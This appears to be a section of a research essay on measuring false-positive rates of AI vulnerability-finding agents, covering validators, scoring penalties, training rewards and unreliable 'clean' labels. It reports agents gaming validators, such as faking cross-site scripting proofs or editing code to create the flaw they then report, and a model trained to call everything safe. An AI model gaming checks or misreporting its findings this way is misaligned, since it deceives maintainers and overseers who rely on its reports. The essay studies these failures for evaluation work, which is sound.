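The comparison tools found changed functions in 15 of the security updates, and the agent labelled four of those updates "unknown". If it had used the label equally often on ordinary changes, it would have had only about a 2% chance of passing all three altered controls by labelling them "unknown". This is some evidence that the agent can tell security fixes from other changes, though the packages also differed in other ways.

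Five controls can expose an agent that reports a vulnerability in everything, but they can't establish a low error rate, since five correct answers are compatible with a true false-alarm rate as high as 45%. The task was also narrower than a search, because the agent had to explain an update. The packages without a security fix may well contain undiscovered vulnerabilities.

Controls like these seem to be rare in studies of agents. Tests that give an agent an entire project with no vulnerabilities and let it decide where to look seem even rarer. One likely reason is that almost nobody can confirm that an entire project is clean.

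### Judging every report by hand

More often, researchers run agents on real projects without knowing which vulnerabilities the code contains, then have people judge the reports. In 2025, Semgrep's researchers reviewed all 445 findings from Claude Code and Codex this way. They confirmed 46 of Claude Code's 330 findings (14%) and 21 of Codex's 115 (18%).

The models are now old, but the study shows how much work the method takes. Many reports about missing permission checks looked correct at first, and the researchers had to test most of them on a running application. Claude Code also often recommended a safer way to build a database query that was already safe, and the researchers decided to count this harmless advice as a false report.

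Semgrep called the remaining 86% and 82% "false positive rates", but they are one minus precision, which depends partly on how many real flaws an application contains. All ten of Claude Code's reports of a certain permission flaw were true in one application, while all seven were false in another. The second application may have had no such flaws, in which case any agent that reported one there would have had a precision of zero, however careful it was.

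Semgrep's figures from June 2026 are much better. With a carefully tuned prompt, Claude Opus 4.8 had a precision of 71% and GPT-5.5 had 69%. Semgrep's product, which combines Opus 4.8 with static analysis, also had 69%. The applications and prompts may have changed along with the models, so the improvement since 2025 may not all be due to the models. Semgrep's own team decided which flaws were real.

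Those three precisions are similar, but the numbers of false reports are very different. Opus 4.8 alone found 13% of the known flaws, while Semgrep's product found 44%. If the code contained 1,000 flaws, Opus would report about 126 of them along with 50 false ones, and the product about 435 along with 190 false ones. The product's false-positive rate on the same code is therefore nearly four times as high. Many customers would accept that to find more flaws, but they can't see the difference from precision alone.

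Li and colleagues studied 24 open-source projects and parts of projects, and state plainly that nobody knows whether these contain vulnerabilities. They asked each tool to look for one type of flaw per project. The two general-purpose agents behaved very differently:

| | Codex with GPT-5.4 | Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings | 44 | 131 |
| False warnings | 9 | 103 |
| Projects with at least one false warning | 6 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
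| Known flaws found in a separate test | 165 of 265 | 192 of 265 |

The project counts come from adding up the published results. Codex used its tools 32 times per warning, compared with 21 for Claude Code, so it seems to have checked more before reporting. Codex also missed more of the known flaws.

Claude Code had access to the whole project but still misread it. In one case, it reported a memory leak in a Linux function that returns early without releasing some memory. But the calling function releases that memory whenever the call fails. Claude Code could have opened the calling function but apparently didn't take it into account.

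Codex helped decide which warnings were false in Li and colleagues' study, so it was judging its own warnings as well as its competitors'. The tools produced far more warnings than people could read, so the researchers had Codex label a sample of 6,442 and checked 621 of its labels by hand. About 94% of those were correct. The hand checks may reduce the problem of Codex judging itself, because they covered up to five "true" and five "false" labels for each tool on each project, which should have been enough to include all 44 of Codex's warnings.

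The largest collection of hand-checked reports is probably Anthropic's. Anthropic (2026) publishes a disclosure dashboard that tracks the flaws its models find in open-source software. By 2 November 2026, the models had produced 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, which Anthropic reports as a true-positive rate of 94.2%.

This figure is also a precision, but a lenient one, because it counts duplicates and "won't fix" findings as real, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). The "won't fix" findings include bugs outside a project's threat model, which are false reports under the definition used here. Lenient counting can change the result greatly. For the 45 reports that Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl, counting every real bug as a success would raise the confirmed share from 11% to 91%.

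The 94% also covers only the candidates that somebody reviewed. Anthropic prioritises the most severe candidates, so the sixth that were reviewed may not resemble the rest. If every unreviewed candidate were false, only 16% of the total would be real. Anthropic sent 3,225 findings to maintainers without the same outside check, some at the maintainers' request, and warns that these may include false positives. Maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported findings, but patches take time, so the patch count doesn't measure accuracy either.

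Hand-checking can approximate a false-positive rate if reviewers judge every report and publish how much code the agent searched. Nearly all files are free of any given flaw, so the number of false reports per file, as in the table above, is a reasonable approximation. Anthropic's dashboard doesn't give the amount of code searched. The method also depends on reviewers judging every report correctly. Li and colleagues spent more than 150 hours on the 355 warnings they used to classify the causes of false alarms, or about 25 minutes each.

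### Programs that check the evidence

Many developers of bug-finding agents try to avoid this work with a *validator*, a program or procedure that accepts a report only if its evidence passes a fixed check. Three kinds are common.

The first uses a planted secret. Before the attack, testers put a long random string somewhere an attacker should not be able to read, such as a file outside the web server's public folder or a table in the database. If the agent returns the string, it must have gained access to that place, because the string is practically impossible to guess.

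A memory checker is more useful for C and C++ programs. It adds tests to the compiled program that stop the program as soon as it reads or writes memory it shouldn't. The agent supplies an input, the validator runs the program on that input, and the report passes if the checker stops the program with a memory error.

Other validators run a proof of concept on two versions of the code. It has to work on the vulnerable version and fail on the fixed one, which ties it to a particular flaw. CyberGym, a benchmark of known flaws in C and C++ programs, uses this rule. A newly discovered flaw has no fixed version yet, so Cloudflare's agents also have to propose a patch, and a test has to fail before the patch and pass after it. This evidence is weaker when a model writes both the test and the patch, because a patch that disables a feature could make the test pass.

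### XBOW's "zero false positives"

Dolan-Gavitt made the best-known case for validators in his 2025 talk, the source of the medical-test comparison. XBOW had found that many false reports still got through when it asked a language model whether a reported flaw was real. So XBOW asks the agent for evidence and checks that evidence with ordinary code.

To prove an SQL injection, for example, the agent must supply two web requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response time. The agent can adapt the requests to the target, perhaps by encoding them in an unusual way, but the check stays the same.

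XBOW used this approach on web applications from Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. Agents attacked each application 100 times for each of up to four types of flaw. Even if only one attempt in a thousand produced a false report, a third of the clean applications would receive at least one after 400 attempts. By the time of the talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities and had a backlog of about 650 more.

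The validators clearly removed many false reports, but the claim of "zero" is harder to defend, and the slides list exceptions. A planted secret proves that the agent reached the secret's location, but the agent may have used a feature that works as intended, as with the home storage devices mentioned earlier. Dolan-Gavitt also advised testers to change default passwords first, since otherwise many agents "succeed" by logging in as the administrator. The talk did not include the number of reports, out of the 174, that maintainers had rejected.

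### Real flaws that fail the check

A strict validator also rejects some true reports. Dolan-Gavitt described this tradeoff for a flaw that lets an attacker read any file. Requiring only a request that returns the server's password file lets more false reports through, while requiring a script that can fetch any file by name rejects more reports of real flaws.

Patch2Vuln suggests how many true reports a validator might lose. None of the 20 real security updates produced a crash in testing, so a validator that required a crash would have rejected every correct explanation the agent gave. A weaker requirement, that the old and new versions behave differently on some input, would have accepted only one of the ten cases in which the agent had found the right function. For Expat, an XML parser, the agent correctly identified a fix for integer overflows, but none of the 41 test inputs showed a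 difference. David and Gervais allowed only small, safe tests, so an agent with more freedom would probably have confirmed more of the correct explanations.

The two-version rule can also reject real flaws because it rejects any input that crashes the patched program. PAGENT, the agent in *Program Analysis Guided LLM Agent for Proof-of-Concept Generation* (2026), sometimes produced such inputs, which can mean that the patch was incomplete or that the agent had come across a different flaw. It produced almost three times as many of them as any other agent in the comparison, partly because it tries to reach as much of the code around the target as it can.

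Some flaws have no obvious automatic check. If one customer can open another customer's invoice, the server returns an ordinary page and nothing crashes, so the validator needs a record of who is allowed to see the invoice. Alternatively, a person who understands the application can hide a secret in the other customer's account and check whether it leaks. XBOW found a permission flaw in the project-management program Redmine after planting secrets by hand. In Semgrep's 2025 study, missing or faulty permission checks made up 19 of Claude Code's 46 real findings, so a validator that couldn't confirm such flaws would have lost about 40% of the real findings.

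Cloudflare treats any finding without a working proof of concept as fake. That is reasonable for a company with thousands of findings to sort, but a finding it treats as fake can still be a vulnerability. Cloudflare also declines to state how many real flaws it misses, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in its code.

### False reports that pass it

Agents also get false evidence past validators. Dolan-Gavitt gave three examples, all involving cross-site scripting (an attacker's script running in a visitor's browser). XBOW's validator opened a web address the agent supplied and checked whether a particular message popped up.

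In the first case, the agent supplied an address that began with `javascript:`, which tells the browser to run the text that follows as a script. The message appeared, but the website played no part in producing it. In the second, XBOW had switched off a browser rule that stops one site's scripts from accessing another site's pages, and the agent used this to rewrite the browser's history. In the third, the validator also accepted a message in the browser's developer log, and an agent exploited that.

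Cloudflare found similar behaviour in agents that work on source code. Some edited the program to make their own exploit work, then reported the flaw they had just created. Others wrote a test showing that a function meant to run commands did so, and called that a critical vulnerability. Cloudflare now runs every proof on an untouched copy of the code. The agent must also state who the attacker is and which boundary the attack crosses before it can file a report. A separate agent, which can't file findings of its own, tries to disprove the report.

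These fixes close only the holes that somebody has noticed. A validator's error rate on one worthless proof is also a poor predictor of how it will perform against an agent that keeps trying. If a validator wrongly accepts 2% of worthless proofs, and an agent submits 50 different ones for the same imaginary flaw, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. The chance could be higher if the agent learns from each rejection.

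### Running the whole pipeline on clean code

Multiplying an agent's false-positive rate by its validator's doesn't give a reliable combined rate, because the agent chooses which evidence to submit and can choose whatever the validator is worst at checking. Measuring how often the combination fails requires running the whole system on clean targets, with the same number of attempts that customers or maintainers would face.

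Clean targets are particularly good at exposing cheating. On a vulnerable application, an agent may find the real flaw before it needs to trick the validator. When there is no real flaw, a trick is the only way to get a report accepted. As Dolan-Gavitt put it, "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" (a *zero-day* is a flaw still unknown to the software's developers). If an application has no cross-site scripting flaw, any accepted report of one reveals a weakness in the validator, and the evidence shows where it is.

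Evaluators can make such a test harder and more realistic by including hard negatives. For example, a file manager that lets an administrator read any file on the server would test whether the pipeline accounts for the threat model. The secrets must be in the same places as on a vulnerable target, or the agent will have nothing to retrieve by mistake.

The number of reports left after each stage is also worth recording, because the final count doesn't show how many each stage removed. clearbluejar added a stage to AISLE's scanner in which the model had to trace each reported flaw back to a point where an attacker could supply data. This stage reduced Gemma's 30 findings to five. When clearbluejar gave it a correct report of the FreeBSD overflow, which the original run had missed, the stage kept the report in all five attempts.

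That is encouraging, but the only real defect among the 30 reports was the deadlock, and clearbluejar doesn't say whether it was among the five that survived. When 29 of 30 reports are false, a filter that discards 25 will usually look good even if it can't tell real flaws from false reports. Testing whether it can would require running the full pipeline several times on both the vulnerable and the repaired code, then counting the real flaws it discards and the false reports it lets through.

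## How prompts, rewards and prior knowledge change what a model reports

A model's false-positive rate depends on its prompt, which answers earned rewards during training, and any prior exposure to the target. GPT-5.4's rate on AWS's benchmark fell from 81% to 10% when the prompt included a request for proof.

### Asking for a flaw, and allowing "none"

The instruction "find the vulnerability in this file" presupposes that the file has one. If the file is clean, the truthful answer doesn't do what the user asked, and developers train models to do what users ask. The wording "List any vulnerabilities in this file, or answer 'none'" avoids this problem. A report form can also presuppose a flaw, such as by requiring a severity and a line number.

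Prompts for tests on clean targets should normally allow the model to report no vulnerabilities. But if a product's own prompt presupposes a flaw, evaluators should test the product with that prompt, because its customers will receive the resulting false reports. It is unclear how much the presupposition alone affects false reports, since published tests have mostly varied other parts of the prompt.

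Walker (2026), in *Benchmarking Opus 4.6 For Vuln Detection*, varied how much evidence Claude Opus 4.6 had to give. Walker works at ZeroPath, which sells AI vulnerability scanning. He ran the model on 435 vulnerable C functions from PrimeVul and their repaired versions, and asked it for a list of flaws, which could be empty. In the fourth set-up, the model also had to submit its findings to a judge agent, then revise or drop them.

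Opus 4.6 later compared the findings with the CVE entry and the fix. A known flaw counted as found only if the model reported it in the vulnerable version and not in the repaired one. The table gives medians of three runs, with the net score calculated from the two "flagged" columns.

| Set-up | Known flaw found | Vulnerable functions flagged | Fixed functions flagged | Pair-correct | Net score |
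|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No evidence required | 27.1% | 63.4% | 52.4% | 13.6% | 0.11 |
| Limited evidence | 25.1% | 52.2% | 36.6% | 19.3% | 0.16 |
| Extensive, structured evidence | 27.6% | 54.6% | 37.7% | 20.1% | 0.17 |
| Extensive evidence and a judge | 28.5% | 57.2% | 43.2% | 23.2% | 0.14 |

When even limited evidence was required, the share of fixed functions flagged fell by 16 percentage points, while detection fell by only two. A single false-positive rate quoted for Opus 4.6 from this test could be either 37% or 52%.

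The judge improved detection and pair-correct slightly, but the model flagged more fixed functions and the net score fell. Going by these figures, the model got about 9% of pairs backwards with the judge and 3% without it. The set-up with the judge was also the least consistent, getting 40% of pairs right in at least one of the three runs but only 11% in all three. Some of its higher pair-correct score is therefore probably luck.

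The fixed column is an upper limit on the share of fixed functions that drew a false report, because not every flagged function is an error. In 16–27% of pairs, the model reported something in the fixed version that it hadn't reported in the vulnerable one. Walker doubts that so many repairs introduced new flaws, and he is surely right. But a model this inconsistent could report an old, real flaw in one version and miss it in the other.

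Some set-up changes mainly affect how readily a model flags code. In *Trusting the Tool*, one DeepSeek model flagged 45% of vulnerable functions and about 27% of fixed ones with its reasoning mode off. With reasoning on, it flagged 78% and about 64%. The false-positive rate more than doubled, while the net score fell slightly, from about 0.18 to 0.14. The paper also cites an experiment in which Shahriar and colleagues added task framings, author names and earlier verdicts to the prompt. These additions affected all eight models tested, mostly by changing how readily they flagged code.

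Instructions can also push a model toward calling code safe. *Trusting the Tool* reports a small preliminary test on 30 pairs in which a model worked through a checklist of possible problems. The number of correct pairs fell from ten to five or six, because the model was more likely to call a function safe once it had completed the list. When the model was instead asked to reconsider its verdict in light of the concerns, it changed seven verdicts, and five of those changes turned a correctly cleared function into a false alarm.

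### A static analyser's notes in the prompt

Many products give a model the output of a static analyser along with the code. To find out what happens when that output is wrong, the same researchers wrote an analyser that lists the checks protecting each risky operation in a function, and anything the function fails to guarantee. Its notes describe single operations and give no overall verdict.

The main study used 187 patched pairs from PrimeVul and falsified some of the notes. A *false assurance* stated that a vulnerable function contained the check it was missing, and cited a line. A *false alarm* stated that a repaired function lacked the check that the repair had added. The study compared both with true notes about the same operations, because any note draws attention to the operation it mentions.

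False assurances in the notes reduced the share of vulnerable functions that DeepSeek's model detected from 75% to 64%. False alarms lowered, rather than raised, the share of fixed functions it wrongly flagged, from 33% with true notes to 21%. When told that a check was missing, the model usually looked for it and found it. Its answers contradicted 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

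The results were similar across eleven model configurations from four vendors, and false alarms did not significantly raise the false-positive rate in any of them. In a replication with seven more models, false assurances lowered detection by 13 to 19 points in four of them.

When asked separately to verify each note against the code, the DeepSeek model refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Adding this step before the audit raised its detection rate when the notes were false assurances from 54% to 66% on 300 new pairs. The gain for a second model was half as large and could have been due to chance.

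On a clean target, a comment or tool report that calls the code safe may lead a model to clear it without checking, which looks like a correct answer. Evaluators can remove such assurances, or add equally confident ones to vulnerable code and see whether the model still finds the flaw.

The study also shows that evaluators can easily overestimate a prompt if they test it on the same functions they used to choose it. Rewording the assurances as claims to verify raised detection from 64% to 82% on the functions the researchers had used to choose the wording, but only from 38% to 45% on other functions, an increase that was not statistically significant. A vendor will overstate its product's accuracy in the same way if it adjusts its prompt until a particular clean target produces no false reports, then publishes the result on that target.

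### When a doubtful report pays

How sure a system should be before it reports a flaw depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a correct report earns 1 point, a false report loses *c* points, and silence earns nothing. If the chance that a report is correct is *p*, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*.

This is positive whenever *p* is greater than *c* / (1 + *c*).

| Penalty for a false report (*c*) | Reporting pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
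|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 20% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 9 | 90% |

The penalty *c* should reflect how many false reports people will accept for each real one. If maintainers would read four false reports to get one real one, the threshold should be 20%, so *c* should be 0.25.

A benchmark that contains only known flaws and counts how many a system finds sets *c* to zero, so every guess has a positive expected score, however unlikely it is to be right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), written mostly at OpenAI, makes this argument about language models in general. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses outscores an otherwise identical model that answers "I don't know" when unsure. The paper proposes stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t* / (1 − *t*) points for a wrong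 answer, which is the same rule solved for *c*.

Including clean code in a test penalizes false reports even without negative marks. If the test awards a point for each correct verdict, a model that reports a flaw in clean code loses the point it would have earned by answering "no flaw", so reporting a flaw improves its expected score only when a real flaw is more likely than not.

With a bug bounty, the threshold for submitting a report is close to zero. curl's programme paid a little over $1,100 on average for a confirmed vulnerability, so an AI-written report that cost a dollar to produce would be worth submitting if it had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of being accepted. Ending the bounty removed the payment, but reporters can still seek public credit for a finding at the same low cost. A programme could also raise *c*, the penalty for a false report, for example by taking a deposit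 and keeping it if the report proves bogus, though that would deter honest newcomers as well.

### The AI Cyber Challenge's accuracy multiplier

The AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA from 2023 to 2025, penalised inaccurate submissions. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems searched real C and Java projects for flaws and repaired them without human help. Proving a flaw by crashing the program earned up to 2 points, a working patch up to 6, and correctly linking the two up to 4 more.

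AIxCC (2025), the organisers' scoring guide, multiplied a system's points on each challenge by

1 − (1 − *r*)⁴,

where *r* is the share of its submissions that were accurate. Inaccurate submissions included proofs that caused no reproducible crash, patches that fixed nothing, and wrong verdicts on a static analyser's warning. The organisers wanted to discourage brute force, in which a system submits guess after guess until one is accepted.

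The multiplier lowers a score substantially only when accuracy is very low. A system loses almost nothing at 90% accuracy, 6% of its points at 50%, and 13% at 40%. At 5% accuracy, roughly the confirmation rate of curl's reports in 2025, it would lose 81%.

Suppose a system has proved, patched and linked three flaws in one challenge. It has made nine accurate submissions, worth 36 points if it was quick, and one inaccurate one. Another failed proof would lower its score by about 0.04 points, while a successful one would add 2, so submitting raises its expected score if the chance of success is above about 2%. If it had made nine inaccurate submissions, the threshold would be about 18%. The penalty therefore does little to restrain a system that has been accurate so far.

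A penalty that multiplies a system's score has no effect on a clean challenge, because a system that finds no real flaw already scores zero. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, count eight scored challenges in which the systems had to examine a code change that contained no planted flaw. The organisers used them to see whether the systems would discover unknown flaws. A system that found none could submit any number of bad proofs on these challenges without penalty. Subtracting a fixed number of points for each bad submission would have kept the penalty in place.

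The multiplier still changed the ranking of two security companies, Theori and Trail of Bits. Theori had more points before the penalty, but it lost 16.3 points for inaccuracy and finished third, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. According to Trail of Bits' *Buckle up, Buttercup, AIxCC’s scored round is underway!* (2025), second place paid $3 million and third place $1.5 million, so the inaccurate submissions cost Theori $1.5 million.

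False reports were only part of the reason for that penalty. About 62% of Theori's proofs were accurate, compared with 32% of its patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the low figures mostly to bursts of invalid submissions on a few challenges, so the percentages may not reflect how the system usually behaved.

The final also included 13 static-analysis warnings, of which five were false. Three of the seven teams designed their systems to either confirm a warning or stay silent. This kept the systems from wrongly dismissing real flaws, but also from earning a point for recognising a false alarm.

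### Training a model to answer "no flaw"

Developers often improve a model with *reinforcement learning*. The model writes several answers to a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developers adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. If every task contains a flaw, the scorer never rewards "no flaw found", so training makes that answer rarer. Including clean code adds tasks for which "no flaw found" is the right answer.

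In *From SFT to RL*, Li, Yu and Wang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on vulnerable C and C++ functions and their repaired versions. Each function came with type definitions and the functions it calls. Their method compares each answer's reward with the average for the same function. Suppose the model writes four answers about a repaired function, and three report the repaired flaw. With a reward of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, the average is −0.5. The answer that clears the function is 1.5 above average, so training makes it more likely. But if all four answers report the flaw, their rewards all equal the average and the model learns nothing from them.

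The researchers first trained the model to imitate a larger one, DeepSeek R1, so that it would be likely to give some correct answers from the start. When DeepSeek R1 could see the CVE description and the fix while producing the example answers, the smaller model learned to cite CVE numbers and types of flaw that were not in the code. The smaller model got about three times as many pairs right when the researchers trained it only on answers that DeepSeek R1 had worked out correctly from the code alone.

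They then compared four rewards for the reinforcement-learning stage:

- *Label:* +1 for correctly calling the function vulnerable or safe, −1 otherwise.
- *Type:* +1 for naming the right type of flaw or a closely related one, −1 otherwise.
- *Cause:* +1 if another model, acting as judge, finds that the explanation matches the real cause, −1 otherwise.
- *Rubric:* a weighted score, with 40% for the type of flaw, 20% for its location and 40% for the explanation. The judge uses a separate specification for each function.

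Rewarding the model for correct labels made it worse than it had been before reinforcement learning, because the reward reinforced lucky guesses along with sound reasoning. Rewarding it for naming the correct vulnerability type led it to call nearly everything safe.

Arithmetic helps explain that collapse. In a sample of its answers, the untrained model named an acceptable vulnerability type in only about 12% of the cases where it correctly called a function vulnerable. If it flags every function, names the right type in 12% of the vulnerable ones, and loses a point for any report on fixed code, it averages −0.88 points per function on a set that is half vulnerable. A model that calls every function safe averages zero, because its gains on the fixed half cancel its losses on the vulnerable half. Calling everything safe therefore scores better until the model can tell the vulnerable and fixed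 versions apart.

Rewarding the cause or using the rubric worked better. The table shows the results for the rubric. Its first two columns and the net score are calculated from the published pair outcomes.

| Stage of training | Known flaw identified in vulnerable code | Repaired flaw reported in fixed code | Pair-correct | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 9% | 5% | 7% | 0.04 |
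| After imitation | 17% | 5% | 15% | 0.12 |
| After reinforcement learning | 26% | 10% | 21% | 0.16 |

The final model got almost as many pairs right as DeepSeek R1, which is far larger. A second judge that was not used in training gave it nearly the same score as the first, so the model had probably not just learned to produce answers that the first judge scored highly.

Reinforcement learning also doubled the rate at which the model reported the repaired flaw. A report from the final model multiplies the odds of a real flaw by about 2.6, compared with 3.2 after imitation alone. Whether reinforcement learning was worthwhile depends on *c*. It helps people who mainly want to find more flaws, but a maintainer with little time to check reports might prefer the model trained by imitation alone.

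The fixed-code column leaves out many possible false reports because Li and colleagues, like Lu and colleagues, don't count a report of some other flaw in fixed code as a false alarm. They acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on precision.

This rule is defensible for measurement but would make a poor reward. On fixed code, reporting an invented flaw would earn the same reward as answering "no flaw found". On vulnerable code, both answers would be wrong and receive the same penalty. The training rewards seem to have followed this rule, and if so, they did not discourage the model from inventing unrelated flaws. Developers could discourage this by also training on code written to be safe, with unrelated weaknesses removed, and penalising every flaw reported in it.

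### Public test cases and remembered fixes

A model may have read a test case, its answer or the original repair during training. It could then clear a fixed function because it recognises the current version, without working out why the code is safe. Or it could associate the function's name with a famous CVE and flag both the vulnerable and fixed versions. Memory can therefore lower or raise the measured false-positive rate. The OWASP list example has the same weakness.

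A model's prior exposure to test data affects comparisons within the test less than absolute rates. *Trusting the Tool* could not rule out that its models had seen PrimeVul. Any memory of a function would be present whether its notes were true or false, so memory can't easily explain the difference in results between the two. It could still have affected how many fixed functions the models flagged overall.

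A model can also recognise the style of a test without having seen the item before. Some of the planted flaws in the AI Cyber Challenge were backdoors marked with the word "flag", a convention from hacking contests. If every flawed item in a set has such a marker, a model can identify the clean items because they lack one.

Unpublished targets are the most direct remedy. The competition's organisers made most of the flaws by hand, and DARPA kept the planted flaws out of the public versions of the projects. But a system could compare the challenge code with the public code and look for the flaw in whatever had changed. The organisers warned that this would probably lead to disqualification. They also said that building a model to work as a lookup table of projects and their flaws was against the spirit of the competition. Such rules can restrain teams, but they can't stop a model that has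 memorised a public project from treating an unfamiliar line as suspicious. The organisers are also publishing their challenges, and later models can then learn those too.

Another option is to use repairs made after the model's training data ends. For their own comparison runs on the competition's challenges, Zhang and colleagues chose a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet whose training data stopped in October 2024, before the final's challenges existed. However, the vulnerable version may have been public for years before the repair, so the training data could include that version but not the fixed one, even if it doesn't include the CVE. An agent with internet access can also look up the repair, so evaluators need to block or log its searches. They also have to collect new repairs for each generation of models.

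If developers know that every target is clean, they can get a perfect result by instructing the system to report nothing. Evaluators can prevent this by mixing clean and vulnerable targets in random order and keeping the proportion secret. When a clean target is paired with a vulnerable one, they should also run the two in separate sessions so that the system can't compare them.

The people who judge the reports can be biased as well. A reviewer who believes a target is clean may dismiss a real discovery, while one who knows it is vulnerable may accept a vague report. When *Trusting the Tool* measured how often models disputed notes, the annotators' worksheets omitted each answer's test condition and whether its verdict was correct. Evaluators of bug-finding systems can likewise give reviewers the code and the report without the target's label. This matters most when a system reports a flaw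 other than the one under test, because there is no answer key for that flaw and the verdict depends on the reviewer's judgement.

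## How far repairs, audits and testing show that code is clean

A report counts as false only if the target lacks the reported flaw. Someone who writes a small test program can make sure of that, but nobody can for a large existing project. Evaluators therefore call real code clean on weaker grounds: developers have repaired a flaw in it, nobody has recorded one, experts have audited it, or extensive testing has found no flaws in it.

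### Repairs that miss part of the flaw

The usual evidence that a repair works is that an input which used to crash the program no longer does. Suppose a server copies usernames into a fixed-size buffer without checking their length, both when users log in and when they change their names. A developer who has seen only a crash at login may add the check only there. The original input then no longer crashes the server, but an attacker can still overflow the buffer by changing to a name that is too long.

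Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found incomplete repairs while running their benchmark, *CyberGym*. They collected 1,507 known flaws in 188 C and C++ projects from OSS-Fuzz, which stores an input that triggers each flaw. They located each repair by finding the first commit at which the stored input no longer crashed the program. They then gave AI agents the vulnerable version and a short description of the flaw, and asked them to write an input that crashed this version but not the repaired one.

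The agents produced 759 inputs, across 60 projects, that crashed the repaired versions. The researchers compared the error reports from these crashes with those from the original flaws, examined the closest matches by hand, and found 18 incomplete repairs in 15 projects. One of the 18 still affected the project's latest version. The researchers have since replaced the 18 supposedly fixed versions with later ones in which the repair is complete.

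The 18 repairs known to be incomplete are 1.2% of the 1,507, but the true share is probably higher because nobody had asked the agents to attack the repairs. Even the best model reproduced only 22% of the flaws in a sample of 300, and an agent that can't reach a flaw is unlikely to expose a gap in the repair.

Wang and colleagues also ran the 759 inputs on the latest versions of the programs, and 35 still caused crashes. Those 35 crashes came from nine unrelated flaws that nobody had reported, which had been in the code for at least 969 days on average. The other 724 inputs no longer caused crashes, presumably because developers had since repaired or rewritten the code. The number of distinct flaws behind the 759 original crashes is unknown, since many inputs may trigger the same flaw, and not every crash is a vulnerability. Still, in nearly a third of the projects, an agent produced an input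 that crashed a version labelled as fixed. An evaluator who marked every report on a fixed version as false would have rejected some reports that came with a working demonstration.

### Patches written by AI

AI systems now write many of the patches too. Stenberg finds that AI analysers can often suggest a patch for a flaw they report, but the patch usually isn't a complete fix.

*How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026), from the password manager company 1Password, reports a larger test. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 tried to repair six recently disclosed vulnerabilities in open-source software, including the Linux kernel and Chrome. Each model made 540 attempts at each vulnerability, with guidance that was sometimes wrong. The researchers excluded 400 attempts in which a model appeared to look up the real patch, which left 6,080.

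Only 26.0% of the patches closed the vulnerability without side effects. Another 20.1% closed it but damaged the program in some other way, such as making it reject valid input. The remaining 53.9% left the vulnerability open, added a new one, or did both. The share of clean fixes rose to only 31% with correct guidance and fell to 15% with wrong guidance.

More than a third of the patches that closed the vulnerability were fragile. In Spring AI, a Java library, an attacker could send text to a component that would run it as code. Both models often altered certain characters in the user's input, which stopped the attack they were shown but might not stop one written differently. A sound repair would replace the component with a restricted one.

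These percentages don't apply to patches in general, because 1Password chose vulnerabilities that needed changes in several places. Results also varied widely among the six, and the company acknowledges feedback that its cost limits and default settings may have limited the models' performance. Even so, more than half of the repaired versions in this sample would have been vulnerable, so asking a model to repair vulnerable code is a risky way to produce clean targets.

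A repair becomes more trustworthy after people have tried and failed to break it. According to Stenberg, when curl publishes its vulnerabilities and their fixes, "an army of AI-using researchers" immediately searches for similar mistakes and for gaps in the fixes. Evaluators therefore have to choose between recent repairs, which are less likely to be in a model's training data, and older ones, which people have had longer to test.

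### Clean because nobody has recorded a flaw

Many datasets take their clean functions from the rest of a project's code, where nobody has reported a vulnerability. These labels are difficult to check. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft and colleagues (2023) checked samples from four datasets, but only of functions labelled vulnerable. There was no authoritative source for checking the clean labels in real code.

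The labels that could be checked were often wrong. Each was compared with the vulnerability report or scanner warning behind it to see whether the labelled code was related to the problem.

| Dataset | "Vulnerable" labels that were correct |
|---|---|
| Juliet | 100% |
| Devign | 80.0% |
| Big-Vul | 54.3% |
| D2A | 28.6% |

Juliet's flaws are deliberate, while the other three collections contain real code. The check was also fairly lenient, since nobody tested whether an attacker could exploit the flaws.

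Wrong labels of this kind can make a good tool look bad. If the mislabelled functions in Big-Vul are safe, a perfect tool would flag only about 54% of the functions labelled vulnerable and would appear to miss the rest. Adjusting the tool to flag more of them would train it to raise false alarms.

The history of curl suggests how long a function can be wrongly labeled clean. Stenberg traces each confirmed vulnerability to the commit that introduced it. In *A twenty-five years old curl bug*, he reports that curl had published 161 vulnerabilities by December 2024, and that the median one had been in the code for 2,583 days, just over seven years. Throughout that time, a dataset that relied on published vulnerabilities could have listed the affected function as clean. The median covers only flaws that somebody eventually found, so those still hidden may turn out to be older.

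A label can also become wrong without any change to the function. Suppose a function copies data into a buffer without checking the length, and every function that calls it checks the length first. The code is safe until a developer adds a caller that doesn't check the length. The copying function's text stays the same, so a label attached to that text alone can't be right both before and after. Likewise, some of the 4,827 scanner warnings made false by a convention in GPAC would become true if one of the functions that never return null began to do so.

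### What two expert audits of curl left behind

An *audit* is a planned search for flaws, usually by outside experts with a fixed amount of time. It should be better evidence that code is clean than an absence of reports, because somebody has looked. curl has had several audits, and its records of when each flaw entered the code make it possible to check what the auditors missed.

The security company Cure53 audited curl in 2016. By December 2022, curl's developers had fixed another 71 vulnerabilities, Stenberg (2022) wrote in *The 2022 curl security audit*. Of these, 42 had been in the version that Cure53 examined. If evaluators had used that version as a clean target in 2016, they would have counted correct reports of those 42 vulnerabilities as false.

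In September 2022, Trail of Bits began a second audit of curl, with 380 hours of planned work, and its engineers volunteered about another week. Stenberg thought they had probably spent more time on curl's security than anyone before them. They found two vulnerabilities, the second with a fuzzer that was still running after they finished their report. During the audit, other people reported three vulnerabilities that the auditors had not found, so the auditors found two of at least five.

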